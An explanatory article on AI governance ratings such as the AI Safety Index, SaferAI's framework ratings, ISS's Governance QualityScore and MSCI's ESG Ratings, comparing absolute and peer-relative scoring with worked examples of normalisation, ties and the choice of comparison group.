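# Peer comparison in AI governance ratings: scoring companies against an industry baseline that moves

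## What AI governance ratings measure, and the two ways to score a company

An AI governance rating is a published score, grade or rank of how well a company manages and oversees the AI it builds or uses. Nonprofits, university researchers and commercial data firms publish these ratings. Some cover only "frontier" developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Others cover ordinary listed companies, for which AI is one risk among many. Readers usually want to know whether a company governs AI well, but a good score may mean only that it governs AI better than the other companies rated. Readers can rarely tell which is true from the score alone.

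The two ways to score a company can lead news outlets to describe the same grades very differently. In July 2026, a panel of seven experts for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave its highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) opened with "The safest AI company in the world", though the quotation marks in the title signal some doubt. The technology news site eWeek put the low mark in its headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

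### What goes into a score

Most raters work in roughly the same way. They collect documents such as safety policies, annual reports and technical papers, and some also send the companies a questionnaire. They then score each company on a list of indicators, which are individual questions or criteria, such as whether outside experts can test a model before its release. Finally, they combine the results into a single number or letter.

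AI governance ratings mainly measure what companies have put in writing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so its reviewers have trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates developers' safety policies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, and identifies two further gaps. First, a company may not do what it promised. Elon Musk's company xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results), although its policy committed it to sharing evaluation results. Second, the commitment itself may be poor. A developer can earn a high mark for defining danger thresholds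 even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Conversely, a company with strong internal practices and sparse paperwork will score lower than it deserves.

### Absolute and relative scores

Raters can turn this evidence into a score in two ways. An absolute score measures a company against a written standard, regardless of what other companies do. A relative score measures a company's position among other companies, called the reference group or peer group. The level of practice in that group is the baseline, which may be the group's average, its spread or its best member, depending on the rating.

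A company can raise an absolute score only by doing something differently, as long as the rater leaves the standard alone, but a relative score can also move because a rival changed. An absolute score works like a driving test, where an examiner can pass or fail every candidate because each faces the same list of things a safe driver must do. A relative score works like a race, which has a winner even when every runner is slow, and where a runner who beats last year's time can still finish further down the field.

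The names for this distinction come from educational testing. In 1963 the psychologist Robert Glaser separated "criterion-referenced" measures, which "depend upon an absolute standard of quality", from "norm-referenced" measures, which depend on a relative one (quoted in Fulcher and Svalberg, *Limited aspects of reality*, 2013). A year earlier, Glaser and Klaus had illustrated the idea with machinists. A trainer can list the tasks that an apprentice, a journeyman and a master must each be able to do, then assign a machinist to one of those levels without knowing how any other machinist performs.

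Glaser wanted a second kind of measure for a practical reason, which James Popham, a testing specialist at UCLA, describes in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' association ASCD. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainee bomber crews and compared each score with those of earlier trainees. This suited the military, which had a limited number of places and wanted the strongest candidates. In the late 1950s he took up programmed instruction, a way of teaching in small steps with materials that the designers kept revising until nearly every student learned the content. Nearly every student then scored close to full marks, so ranking them gave teachers no useful information.

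Popham's example is a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. If a student spells 90 percent of them correctly, the absolute interpretation is that the student has mastered 90 percent of the list. The relative interpretation depends on how the comparison group did, and could be the 98th percentile, the 78th or the 30th. Popham also points out that "absolute" and "relative" describe interpretations of a score, not tests themselves, which people who talk about "criterion-referenced tests" tend to miss. A school district can write a test to measure mastery, collect results for several years, and then build percentile tables from the same test. Ratings can also be interpreted both ways. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade each company against a standard, and anyone who has the nine grades can rank the companies.

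An absolute score also has a gap, because a standard does not come with a pass mark. Fulcher and Svalberg complain that within a few years testers confused standards with pass marks, and that "criterion", which for Glaser meant real performance of a real task, came to mean a cut-off score. Whether meeting 60 percent of a written list is enough depends on the requirement, meaning the level of practice adequate for the risk, which can rise as AI systems become more capable. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark", which leaves open how far below 100 percent a company may fall before its practice becomes inadequate.

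Relative scoring lets a rater rank companies without knowing how demanding the indicators ought to be, which helps explain why commercial raters like it. A teaching page from the University of Birmingham gives the example of an exam in which the top 10 percent of students get an A. If the best tenth all score over 80 one year and nobody scores over 75 the next, little harm follows, because grades depend on position. An examiner with a fixed standard has to get the difficulty of the paper right. Raters of AI governance face the same choice in a field with few settled norms, and one who publishes an absolute score has to defend the standard behind it.

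### Six ratings

Six ratings cover most of the ground between these two approaches. The first three concern companies that develop AI models.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the *AI Safety Index*, and the Summer 2026 edition covers nine developers. Staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protections. Reviewers give each company a letter grade in the domains they know, weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades. The institute says the grading scales are based on "absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings".

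SaferAI rates something narrower, the frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these documents on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power because they reasoned that regulators and investors may expect similar assurance from AI companies. The scores are therefore absolute, measured against a standard from outside the AI industry.

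Academics at Stanford and other universities have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers out of 100, using 100 indicators with written notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy each. This index also scores companies in absolute terms, but it measures disclosure about matters such as training data, computing power and use of the model, so a developer could get credit for fully describing a bad practice.

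The other three ratings cover companies well beyond the AI industry. Two are established investor products in which AI is a small part of a much wider assessment.

ISS STOXX's *Governance QualityScore* covers corporate governance as a whole: board structure, executive pay, shareholder rights, and audit and risk oversight. Analysts assess each company on up to 209 factors, compare it with all others in its region, and assign it a decile from 1 (best) to 10. The score is almost purely relative, since some companies must always fall in the bottom decile.

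The ESG Ratings from the index provider MSCI (2026) have seven grades, from AAA to CCC. Each rating is MSCI's opinion of how a company manages the environmental, social and governance risks that could cost it money. MSCI calls the ratings "industry-relative measures" and defines every grade by comparison with global industry peers, so an A means strong management by the standards of the industry. Only the AAA grade has an absolute element, which requires a company to meet a minimum governance threshold and have no direct involvement in any ongoing controversy of the worst category.

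The AIQ Score is the newest of the six and the hardest to classify. AIQA Global, a Chicago firm, launched it in April 2026 for organisations that use AI, including law firms and hospitals. Shashoua (2026), in *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability*, reports that the firm scores 250 data points on a scale from 0 to 200 with a mean of 100, explicitly modelled on an IQ test, and compares companies only within their own sector. These features suggest a relative score, but the firm also ties its method to published standards such as the EU AI Act, and its co-founder Chase Malackowski says that anyone could regrade a company's systems of two years ago and get the same score. The score can be both relative and reproducible if the firm keeps the old comparison data. If the firm holds the mean at 100 while the companies in a sector improve, an unchanged company will score lower on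 today's scale than it did on the old one.

| Rating | Publisher | Subject | Scale | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of frontier developers | A+ to F | Absolute |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Developers' frontier safety frameworks | 0–100% | Absolute |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Academic team led from Stanford | Developers' disclosure | 0–100 | Absolute |
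| Governance QualityScore | ISS STOXX | Corporate governance of listed companies | 1 (best) to 10 | Relative to region |
| ESG Ratings | MSCI | Management of environmental, social and governance risks | AAA to CCC | Relative to industry, with a minimum for AAA |
| AIQ Score | AIQA Global | Governance of AI in organisations that use it | 0–200, mean 100 | Mixed |

### What different users need to know

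Which kind of score is useful depends on the reader's question. A buyer that will sign with one of four AI vendors regardless needs to know which of them governs AI best, and a relative score shows that directly. eWeek recommends the Future of Life Institute's grades for roughly this purpose, as a benchmark of vendors' governance, and warns readers not to treat them as certificates that a particular model is safe. A buyer that could also reject all four needs an absolute score, because the best of them may still govern AI badly.

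A regulator needs to know whether a company's level is adequate. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for frameworks that meet specified criteria. An official applying either text has to compare a company with a rule, and the company's rank among its peers doesn't show whether it complies.

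Investors can want either a relative or an absolute score. A fund manager who must hold some shares in every industry needs to compare peers, which is what MSCI's grades are for. A lender or insurer worried about lawsuits over AI cares more about a company's absolute exposure, which may be high across a whole sector. AIQA Global hopes to serve investors with "shadow" ratings of every publicly traded company, based on public disclosures. Its first law-firm client, Vedder, wants to show its own clients that it governs its AI well. That is a claim about the absolute quality of its governance, but the score behind it is on a scale whose midpoint is the average.

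Journalists ask about companies' rank and level, and often about how they have changed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that developers had weakened earlier promises to pause, a comparison of each company with its own past. Readers can use scores to make that comparison only if the standard stayed the same between ratings.

Staff at the rated companies need a list of what to fix, not just a score. Stelling and colleagues suggested improvements for each of their 780 company-criterion pairs. Comparison with peers is useful here even to people who care only about a company's absolute level. Once one developer has published detailed capability thresholds or brought in outside auditors, staff at a rival who want the same can answer the objection that it is impractical or premature.

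## How a relative score is calculated

To calculate a relative score, a rater usually gives each company raw points on the indicators, combines them into an absolute score, and then works out where that score falls within the reference group. Raters can do this last step, called normalisation, in several ways, and the same raw points can produce quite different relative scores depending on the method.

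### Five methods applied to the same scores

Suppose a rater scores five companies against a written standard. Company A gets 60 points out of 100, B gets 45, C gets 40, D gets 30 and E gets 25. The simplest relative score is each company's rank, from 1st for A to 5th for E.

Fifth place is last among five companies but excellent among five hundred, so raters of large groups often convert ranks into percentiles. A percentile is roughly the share of the group that a company beats. One common version is:

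percentile = 100 × (companies with a lower score + half of those with the same score) ÷ companies in the group

C has two companies below it and counts as tied with itself, which adds a half, so its percentile is 100 × 2.5 ÷ 5 = 50. The financial data firm LSEG, which covers over 17,000 companies, reports its ESG scores as percentile ranks. Deciles are coarser than percentiles because the rater divides the ranked list into ten equal groups and publishes only each company's group number. Deciles need a long list, since five companies, or the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, cannot fill ten groups.

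Min-max scaling keeps the distances between companies as well as their order. The worst company gets 0, the best gets 100, and the rest fall in between in proportion to their points:

min-max score = 100 × (company's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

The five scores span 35 points and B is 20 points above the lowest, so B gets 100 × 20 ÷ 35, or about 57.

A z-score measures how many standard deviations a company's score is from the group's average. The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores are spread around that average.

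z-score = (company's score − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The mean of the five scores is 40. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The squared distances are 400, 25, 0, 100 and 225, which average 150, so the standard deviation is 12.25. A is 20 points above the mean, so its z-score is 20 ÷ 12.25, or 1.63. Some statisticians divide the sum of the squares by one less than the number of companies, which would lower A's z-score to 1.46. The choice matters in a group this small, though it would make little difference with thousands of companies.

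Distance to the leader is each company's score as a percentage of the best one:

share of leader's score = 100 × company's score ÷ highest score

D has 30 points and A has 60, so D is at 50 percent.

| Company | Raw score | Rank | Percentile | Min-max | z-score | Share of leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 90 | 100 | 1.63 | 100% |
| B | 45 | 2 | 70 | 57 | 0.41 | 75% |
| C | 40 | 3 | 50 | 43 | 0 | 67% |
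| D | 30 | 4 | 30 | 14 | −0.82 | 50% |
| E | 25 | 5 | 10 | 0 | −1.22 | 42% |

Both "half as good as the industry leader" and "14 out of 100" correctly describe D's 30 points, but the first is more flattering to D.

### Adding 15 points to every score

Suppose that all five companies improve by 15 points, to 75, 60, 55, 45 and 40. Their order stays the same, so their ranks and percentiles do too. The min-max scores don't change either. For example, D is still 5 points above the worst company and the range is still 35 points, so D still gets 14. The mean also rises by 15 and the standard deviation stays at 12.25, so the z-scores stay the same.

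Only the percentage of the leader's score changes. D now has 45 points to A's 75, so it rises from 50 to 60 percent, and E rises from 42 to 53 percent. D is still 30 points behind A, although the higher percentage makes it seem to be catching up.

If every company instead improves by the same percentage, even that measure stays the same. After a 25 percent rise, the scores are 75, 56.25, 50, 37.5 and 31.25. D still has 50 percent of the leader's score, and only the raw scores in the table change. However, D's gap to A grows from 30 points to 37.5.

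Suppose every raw score x changes to a + bx, where a is the number of points that everyone gains and b is a positive multiplier. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score and a z-score subtracts the average, which removes a. Both then divide by a measure of spread, which removes b. Distance to the leader only divides, so it removes b but not a.

Normalised scores can hide differences between industries as well as changes over time. If the five companies in a second industry score 12, 9, 8, 6 and 5 out of 100, each score is a fifth of the corresponding score in the first industry, so the two industries have identical ranks, percentiles, min-max scores, z-scores and distances to the leader. A reader who sees only normalised scores cannot tell an industry whose best company meets 60 percent of the standard from one whose best company meets 12 percent.

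### What each method discards

Ranks discard the most information, because they show neither the companies' scores nor the size of the gaps between them. Company A could drop from 60 points to 46 and still be first. The 15-point gap between A and B counts as one place, and so does the 5-point gap between B and C. Deciles also discard the order of companies within each tenth of the list.

Min-max scores and z-scores preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between companies. The gap between A and B is three times the gap between B and C on either scale, as it is in the raw points. Min-max scaling discards the lowest score and the range, a z-score discards the mean and the standard deviation, and distance to the leader discards only the leader's score.

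A rater who publishes the lowest score and the range next to the relative scores therefore lets readers recover the raw scores. If readers know that the lowest score was 25 and the range was 35, they can convert B's 57 back into 45 points, allowing for rounding. Ranks can't be converted back this way, so the rater would have to publish the raw scores.

One clear advantage of ranks is that extreme scores barely affect them. Suppose that A had scored 95 instead of 60 while the other four stayed the same. The ranks would not change, but B's min-max score would fall from 57 to 29, and its share of the leader's score from 75 percent to 47. B's z-score would fall from 0.41 to −0.08, moving it from above average to slightly below, even though its own score had not changed. The effect on min-max scores is especially a problem for small groups such as frontier AI developers, because the best and worst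 companies set the scale for everyone else.

### Normalising before or after combining indicators

Raters also have to decide when to normalise. They can add up the raw points and normalise the total, or normalise each indicator separately and then average the results. The two approaches can give very different rankings.

Suppose companies A to E also score 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, respectively, on a second indicator that has the same weight as the one above. If the rater averages the raw scores, A is first with 54 and E is last with 38.5, which seems sensible given how close the companies are on the second indicator. If the rater applies min-max scaling to each indicator first, A gets 100 and 0 while E gets 0 and 100, so they tie for first place on 50. Averaging the ranks gives an even stranger result, with all five companies tied at an average rank of 3.

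Normalising each indicator before adding them makes a spread of 4 points on one count as much as a spread of 35 points on the other. This can be right when the indicators use unrelated units, such as staff numbers and days of testing. If they share a scale, it can make trivial differences decisive. Adding the scores before normalising also introduces bias, because the indicator with the widest spread then largely decides the order.

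ISS and MSCI both combine first and normalise the total afterwards.

### How ISS turns points into a decile

ISS's guide to Governance QualityScore, *Overview and Updates* (2017), gives the example of a hypothetical company. The company has 23.3 raw points for its board, 56.9 for audit, 28.3 for shareholder rights and 19.2 for executive pay, which add up to 127.7. ISS ranks the companies in the group on each of the four categories, and separately on the total. The example company is in the 8th decile for its board, the 7th for audit, the 5th for shareholder rights, the 10th (the worst) for pay, and the 8th overall.

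ISS ranks companies separately in each of the four categories and again overall, so a reader cannot compare raw points across categories. The company has twice as many points for audit as for shareholder rights, but a worse decile for audit because its peers do even better there. ISS derives the overall decile from the company's 127.7 points and the totals of the other companies, not by averaging the four category deciles, which would give 7.5. In principle, a company could move to a better decile in one category and a worse one overall.

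The basic design has not changed since then. In its March 2026 description, ISS STOXX assigns deciles overall and by category. The firm uses only disclosed information and does not estimate information a company does not disclose.

Decile scoring can lower a company's score over a tiny difference if the company is near a boundary. ISS recently analysed 3,048 US companies, and a tenth of that is about 305. If the deciles came from a single ranked list of that length, the 305th and 306th companies could be a fraction of a point apart and get different scores, while the 1st and 305th would get the same score however far apart they were.

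### Ties, and ISS's three questions on AI

When many companies have the same score, the rater needs a rule for ties, and that rule can affect their ranks more than anything the companies do. ISS's questions on AI are an example.

In October 2025 ISS STOXX (2025) announced that Governance QualityScore would start to cover AI. The three questions, as listed by Ervine (2025), in *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore*, are:

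- whether the board oversees AI (Q468)
- how many directors have AI skills (Q469)
- whether the company has policies and procedures for developing, deploying and monitoring AI (Q470).

Few companies disclose any of these. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) analysed the January 2026 disclosures of 3,048 companies in the S&P 500, which covers large US companies, and the Russell 3000, which covers most of the US stock market. Only 245 companies (8 percent) disclosed board oversight of AI, and 275 (9 percent) disclosed AI policies. More companies, 481 (16 percent), had a director with AI skills, but in the five sectors where such directors are most common, only 128 companies had two or more.

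| Question | Companies disclosing it | Share of 3,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight of AI (Q468) | 245 | 8% |
| At least one director with AI skills (Q469) | 481 | 16% |
| AI policies and procedures (Q470) | 275 | 9% |

ISS infers that most of these companies are using AI in a "policy vacuum". The figures do not establish this, because a company may have an AI policy and not publish it.

Suppose a rater tried to sort the 3,048 companies into deciles by board oversight alone. The top decile would hold about 305 companies, but only 245 have a "yes". The rater would have to fill the remaining 60 places from 2,803 companies with identical answers, and would have no basis for sorting the rest into the nine deciles below.

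Using all three questions still leaves most companies tied. Even if no company gave more than one positive answer, at most 245 + 481 + 275 = 1,001 companies would have any. At least 2,047 companies, or 67 percent, would therefore tie for last place, filling more than six deciles.

Different rules for ties produce very different scores from the same answers. The percentile formula given earlier counts half of the tied companies as beaten, so a company that discloses board oversight is at the 96th percentile and one that doesn't is at the 46th. A score of 46 is in a sense close to average, because the typical company doesn't disclose board oversight either. MSCI calculates its governance percentiles differently, giving the best companies 100, the worst 0, and companies with equal points the same percentile. By that rule, a company that discloses would score 100 and one that doesn't would score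 0. Neither score is wrong, but a reader who saw only the 46 would think much better of the company than one who saw only the 0.

Z-scores don't need a rule for ties, but they reward rare practices very heavily. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the mean on board oversight is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.27. A company with a "yes" gets a z-score of 3.4, and a company with a "no" gets −0.3. If half of the companies disclosed oversight, the same "yes" would get a z-score of only 1. If every company gave the same answer, the standard deviation would be zero and the z-score would be undefined. Min-max scaling would also be undefined, since the highest and lowest scores would be equal. An absolute standard can still score a question on which every company fails.

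ISS largely avoids the problem because it ranks companies on total points. It asks as many as 209 questions about a company, and only three concern AI, so two companies that tie on AI will usually differ on something else. For the same reason, you can learn almost nothing about how a company governs AI from its overall decile. The AI questions may not even count towards the decile yet. In its announcement, ISS STOXX referred clients to a separate document for the dates when it would start scoring its new questions. Some questions never count. In 2017, for example, ISS recorded the number of directors on US boards but gave it zero weight.

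ISS could not use other questions to break ties in the audit category, because few risk factors and controversies are common enough to separate companies. According to the 2017 guide, it does not "force rank" companies with similar practices in this category, and in most regions it uses only a few of the ten deciles, so a company that scores 7 for audit is not necessarily in the seventh tenth of the list. Not forcing a ranking seems right when the data are thin, and it would suit a separate AI category if ISS ever created one.

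How many companies tie also depends on which companies are in the group and what counts as a "yes". ISS-Corporate's *Roughly One-Third of Large U.S. Companies Now Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2025) covers only the S&P 500, and its measure of oversight includes AI competency on the board. By that measure, the "yes" companies would fill the top three deciles.

### How MSCI adjusts for industry

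MSCI uses a form of min-max scaling. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) starts by scoring each company from 0 to 10 on governance and on two to seven environmental and social issues that matter in its industry. MSCI takes a weighted average, in which governance has a weight of at least 33 percent, and then applies this formula:

industry-adjusted score = 10 × (weighted average − industry minimum) ÷ (industry maximum − industry minimum)

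Results below 0 become 0 and results above 10 become 10. MSCI rounds the score to one decimal place and converts it into a letter using seven equal bands. CCC covers scores up to 1.429, BBB runs from 4.286 to 5.714, and AAA starts at 8.571.

MSCI sets the industry minimum between the lowest score and the 5th percentile, and the maximum between the 95th percentile and the highest score. It can go as far as the 10th and 90th percentiles if limits within those ranges would make most rating changes in an industry go in the same direction. This protects the scale from outliers like the score of 95 that halved B's result in the five-company example. But it also discards any differences between companies beyond the same limit. If the maximum is at the 95th percentile in an industry of 200 companies, the top ten or so all get a 10.

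MSCI gives the example of an industry with a minimum of 2.9 and a maximum of 8.1. A company there with a weighted average of 5.5 is halfway between them, so it scores 5.0 and gets a BBB. In an industry with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 6, the same average would score 7.5 and get an AA, two grades higher. An extra tenth of a point on the weighted average adds about 0.2 to the score in the first industry and 0.5 in the second, so ratings are more sensitive to small changes in industries where companies are closely bunched.

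MSCI lowers an industry's minimum to 4 if it would otherwise be higher, and raises the maximum to 6 if it would otherwise be lower. This adds a small absolute element to a relative score. For example, if an industry's limits would have been 4.8 and 7, pure min-max scaling would give a company on 4.8 a score of 0 and a CCC. With the minimum lowered to 4, the company scores 2.7 and gets a B. MSCI acknowledges that, because of this rule, some industries may have no CCC and others no AAA. The rule is a sensible safeguard against rating the lowest-scoring company in a strong industry as terrible, or the highest-scoring company in a weak one as excellent, though it only takes effect when an industry's scores are unusually bunched towards one end of the scale.

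A new version of the model replaced this one on March 23, 2026. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Model History* (2026) does not list a new normalisation formula among the changes, and part of the version number is still reserved for updates to industry minimums and maximums. The step from score to letter did change. MSCI (2026) told clients that it had added a buffer of 0.1 points on either side of each threshold, because scores close to a threshold could otherwise flip back and forth between two letters. A company that already has an AAA now keeps it until its score falls below 8.471. Two companies in the same industry with a score of 8.5 can therefore have different letters, if one was AAA before and the other was AA. MSCI's simulations suggest that the buffer cuts rating changes among borderline companies by about 5 percent.

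Before the industry adjustment, the governance part of the rating is largely absolute. Every company starts with a 10 and loses points for particular failings. In 2013 MSCI began to use ISS's decile product, then called QuickScore, as its main source for governance scores, so it was normalising figures that ISS had already normalised. In 2015 it replaced the deciles with deductions. The score still depends a little on other companies, because MSCI converts deductions to a 0–10 scale by dividing them by a maximum value, which it takes from the 99.5th percentile of deductions among all the companies it covers. In one of its examples, a company with 122.5 points of deductions against a maximum of 128 gets a governance score of 0.4 out of 10.

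### What a mean of 100 leaves open

The AIQ Score, which has an IQ-style mean of 100, has the least documented calculation. Shashoua reports that the data points fall into five groups of 50, but gives no formula or standard deviation.

On modern IQ tests, 100 is the average and a standard deviation is usually worth 15 points, so a score is 100 + 15 × the z-score. On this scale, the five companies score about 124 (A), 106 (B), 100 (C), 88 (D) and 82 (E). If a standard deviation were worth 30 points, A would score 149 and E 63. Someone who hears that a law firm scored 124 can infer that it is above average, but not by how much, because the article doesn't report how many points a standard deviation is worth.

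A rater could instead double each company's percentage of available points, so that 60 percent becomes 120. The mean would then be 100 only if the average company earned half the points. In the five-company example, the scores would be 120, 90, 80, 60 and 50, with a mean of 80. These scores would be absolute, though they look like IQ scores. If all five companies gained 15 raw points, each score would rise by 30, but none would change on an IQ-style scale that the rater re-centred on the new average.

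## How the comparison group is chosen

The same raw score can look strong or weak depending on which companies a rater includes in the average. AI governance raters choose those companies in at least five ways: by region, by industry, by sector regardless of company size, by model capability, and by whether a company has published a particular document.

### Five rules for choosing a group

ISS STOXX compares companies within regions, which it assigns by each company's "Country of Coverage", and draws each region's questions from a library of more than 300. This approach assumes that companies in the same capital market face similar laws and shareholder demands. The assumption is sensible for matters such as voting rights, which depend heavily on national law, but less convincing for AI, because a bank, a hospital chain and a chip designer in the same country use AI in very different ways.

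Regional groups also make it hard to compare companies across borders. When ISS STOXX announced its AI questions, executive Andrew Schultz promoted the product for an "apples-to-apples comparison" across jurisdictions. Investors can compare the underlying answers that way, such as whether a board oversees AI, but not the deciles, because a company may need much better practices to reach the 3rd decile in one region than in another.

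MSCI groups companies by industry. It starts from the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), which it developed with S&P Dow Jones Indices, and combines some of the narrower categories into groups of companies that face "relatively similar Key Issues", the environmental, social and governance topics on which it scores companies. This assumes that a company's line of business determines its risks, which works well for water use or toxic waste. However, none of the 33 key issues listed in MSCI (2026) is AI, so companies in the same group may not have similar AI risks. In 2024, for example, the software group included property trusts that own data centres.

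MSCI can compare a company with several sets of peers. The company's letter rating depends on how it compares with its industry worldwide, but MSCI also ranks its governance against companies in its home market. For executive pay, MSCI uses a narrower group based on industry, market value and region.

AIQA Global compares companies within a sector, whatever their size. Its co-founder Chase Malackowski told Shashoua that AIQA would not compare a healthcare provider with an insurer, and that its method should work for companies with 10 employees or 10,000. Comparing within a sector is reasonable, since hospitals, for example, have similar patients, regulators and uses for AI. Ignoring size is more doubtful, because one partner can probably oversee the AI tools in a ten-person law firm, while a firm of 10,000 needs committees, training and written procedures. If the AIQ Score rewards written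 procedures, small firms could score badly for reasons that have little to do with risk.

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both rate AI developers, but they choose them differently. The table summarises all five rules.

| Rater | Reference group | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ISS STOXX | Covered companies in the same region | Companies in the same capital market face similar expectations |
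| MSCI | Companies in the same industry worldwide | Similar businesses face similar risks |
| AIQA Global | Companies of any size in the same sector | Risks depend on sector, and size matters little |
| Future of Life Institute | Developers at or near the frontier, with at least one from each of three continents | The most capable models carry the most severe risks |
| SaferAI | Companies that promised and published a safety framework | One standard suits every company that made the same promise |

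### How a newcomer changes everyone else's score

The five companies from the previous section score 60, 45, 40, 30 and 25 points. If a sixth company, F, joins the group with 10 points, the min-max scale starts at 10 points instead of 25 and spans 50 points instead of 35. E was the worst company, with a min-max score of 0, but its score now rises to 100 × (25 − 10) ÷ 50 = 30 even though E has changed nothing.

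| Company | Raw score | Min-max: five companies | Min-max: six companies | Percentile: five companies | Percentile: six companies | z-score: five companies | z-score: six companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 92 | 1.63 | 1.58 |
| B | 45 | 57 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| C | 40 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 58 | 0 | 0.32 |
| D | 30 | 14 | 40 | 30 | 42 | −0.82 | −0.32 |
| E | 25 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 25 | −1.22 | −0.63 |
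| F | 10 | – | 0 | – | 8 | – | −1.58 |

Almost every score rises. A's min-max score stays at the maximum, and its z-score falls slightly because F widens the spread of scores as well as lowering the average. Each company's score as a share of the leader's stays the same because A is still the leader.

The effect of adding F depends on its score. If F had 90 points, A's min-max score would fall from 100 to 54, and its score as a percentage of the leader's would fall from 100 to 67 percent. If F had 42 points, no other company's min-max score would change, but C would drop from third place to fourth and from the 50th percentile to the 42nd.

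Dropping the weakest company from the group also lowers the next weakest company's min-max score. If E leaves the original group, D becomes the worst company and its score falls from 14 to 0.

MSCI keeps adding companies to its ratings, many of which disclose little. It says these companies can lower an industry's minimum and so lead to upgrades for the others. If an industry's minimum is 4 and its maximum is 7, a company with a weighted average of 5 gets an industry-adjusted score of 3.3, which is a BB. If weak newcomers lower the minimum to 3, the same company scores 5.0, which is a BBB.

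MSCI limits the problem with two rules that keep a newcomer from moving its peers' ratings on the day it joins. In affected industries, it ignores companies with less than two years of ratings history when it sets the minimum. It also fixes the minimum and maximum at the start of each year, and changes them during the year only if the scores have drifted far enough.

Changing the wider pool can have the same effect on a larger scale. MSCI used to set its limits from the companies in its World index, which covers developed countries. From 2014 to 2016 it moved in three steps to its ACWI index, which also includes emerging markets. By March 2024 it was using all 10,052 companies it rated. A company's positions in 2013 and 2024 are therefore relative to quite different populations.

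### The Future of Life Institute's nine companies

The Future of Life Institute mainly wants to cover companies that have released the most capable models available. It also includes former leaders that still invest in new frontier systems. To identify these companies, staff used the April 11, 2026 rankings from Arena, a site where the public votes on models' answers. They also used older Arena rankings to check whether each company had stayed near the frontier. The institute requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

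This produced a list of nine: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Mistral, a French company, is the only newcomer. The institute does not spell out which criterion Mistral met, but the rule on continents required a European company and the list has no other. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.)

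DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did not have a model in the top ten on the selection date. The institute kept it for one more edition because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". DeepSeek released its V4 model after the cut-off, so it might have qualified without an exception if the institute had checked later.

Choosing companies by capability makes sense if the most capable models are the most dangerous, which is plausible for risks such as cyberattacks. Continued investment matters because a company that has fallen behind can catch up. The rule on continents has little to do with risk and mainly helps readers compare companies in different regions.

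A public leaderboard is an imperfect guide to dangerous capabilities. People vote for answers they like, which doesn't measure whether a model can help build a weapon. A leaderboard may also omit a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release widely. The institute's report describes one such model, Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The omission probably doesn't matter for Anthropic, which would make the list anyway, but it could matter for a company whose best model is not public.

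The index also cannot support conclusions about European developers in general, because Mistral is the only one it includes. The institute nevertheless contrasts Mistral's last place with the EU's leading role in AI regulation.

Mistral's arrival also changes how the other eight companies look. The institute averages its reviewers' grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). Readers can convert these averages to min-max scores, which the institute does not publish.

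| Company | Overall score | Min-max: all nine companies | Min-max: without Mistral and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 84 | 81 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 72 | 68 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 42 | 33 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 24 | 11 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 23 | 11 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 6 | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0 | – |

The nine scores average 1.27, or 1.39 without Mistral. Meta scored 1.32, so adding Mistral moved it from below average to above average. Without Mistral and DeepSeek, xAI would come last. Changing the group should not affect the letter grades, because reviewers grade against a fixed standard.

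### SaferAI's twelve published frameworks

SaferAI's comparison group is the companies that promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish frontier safety frameworks and then did so. Stelling and colleagues rated all twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They included the smaller companies so that the rest of the industry could learn from any good practices there.

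Six companies had promised to publish a framework but had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. SaferAI understandably left these eight companies out, because it rates documents and they had none to rate. The median score of 18 percent therefore describes only the companies that published a framework.

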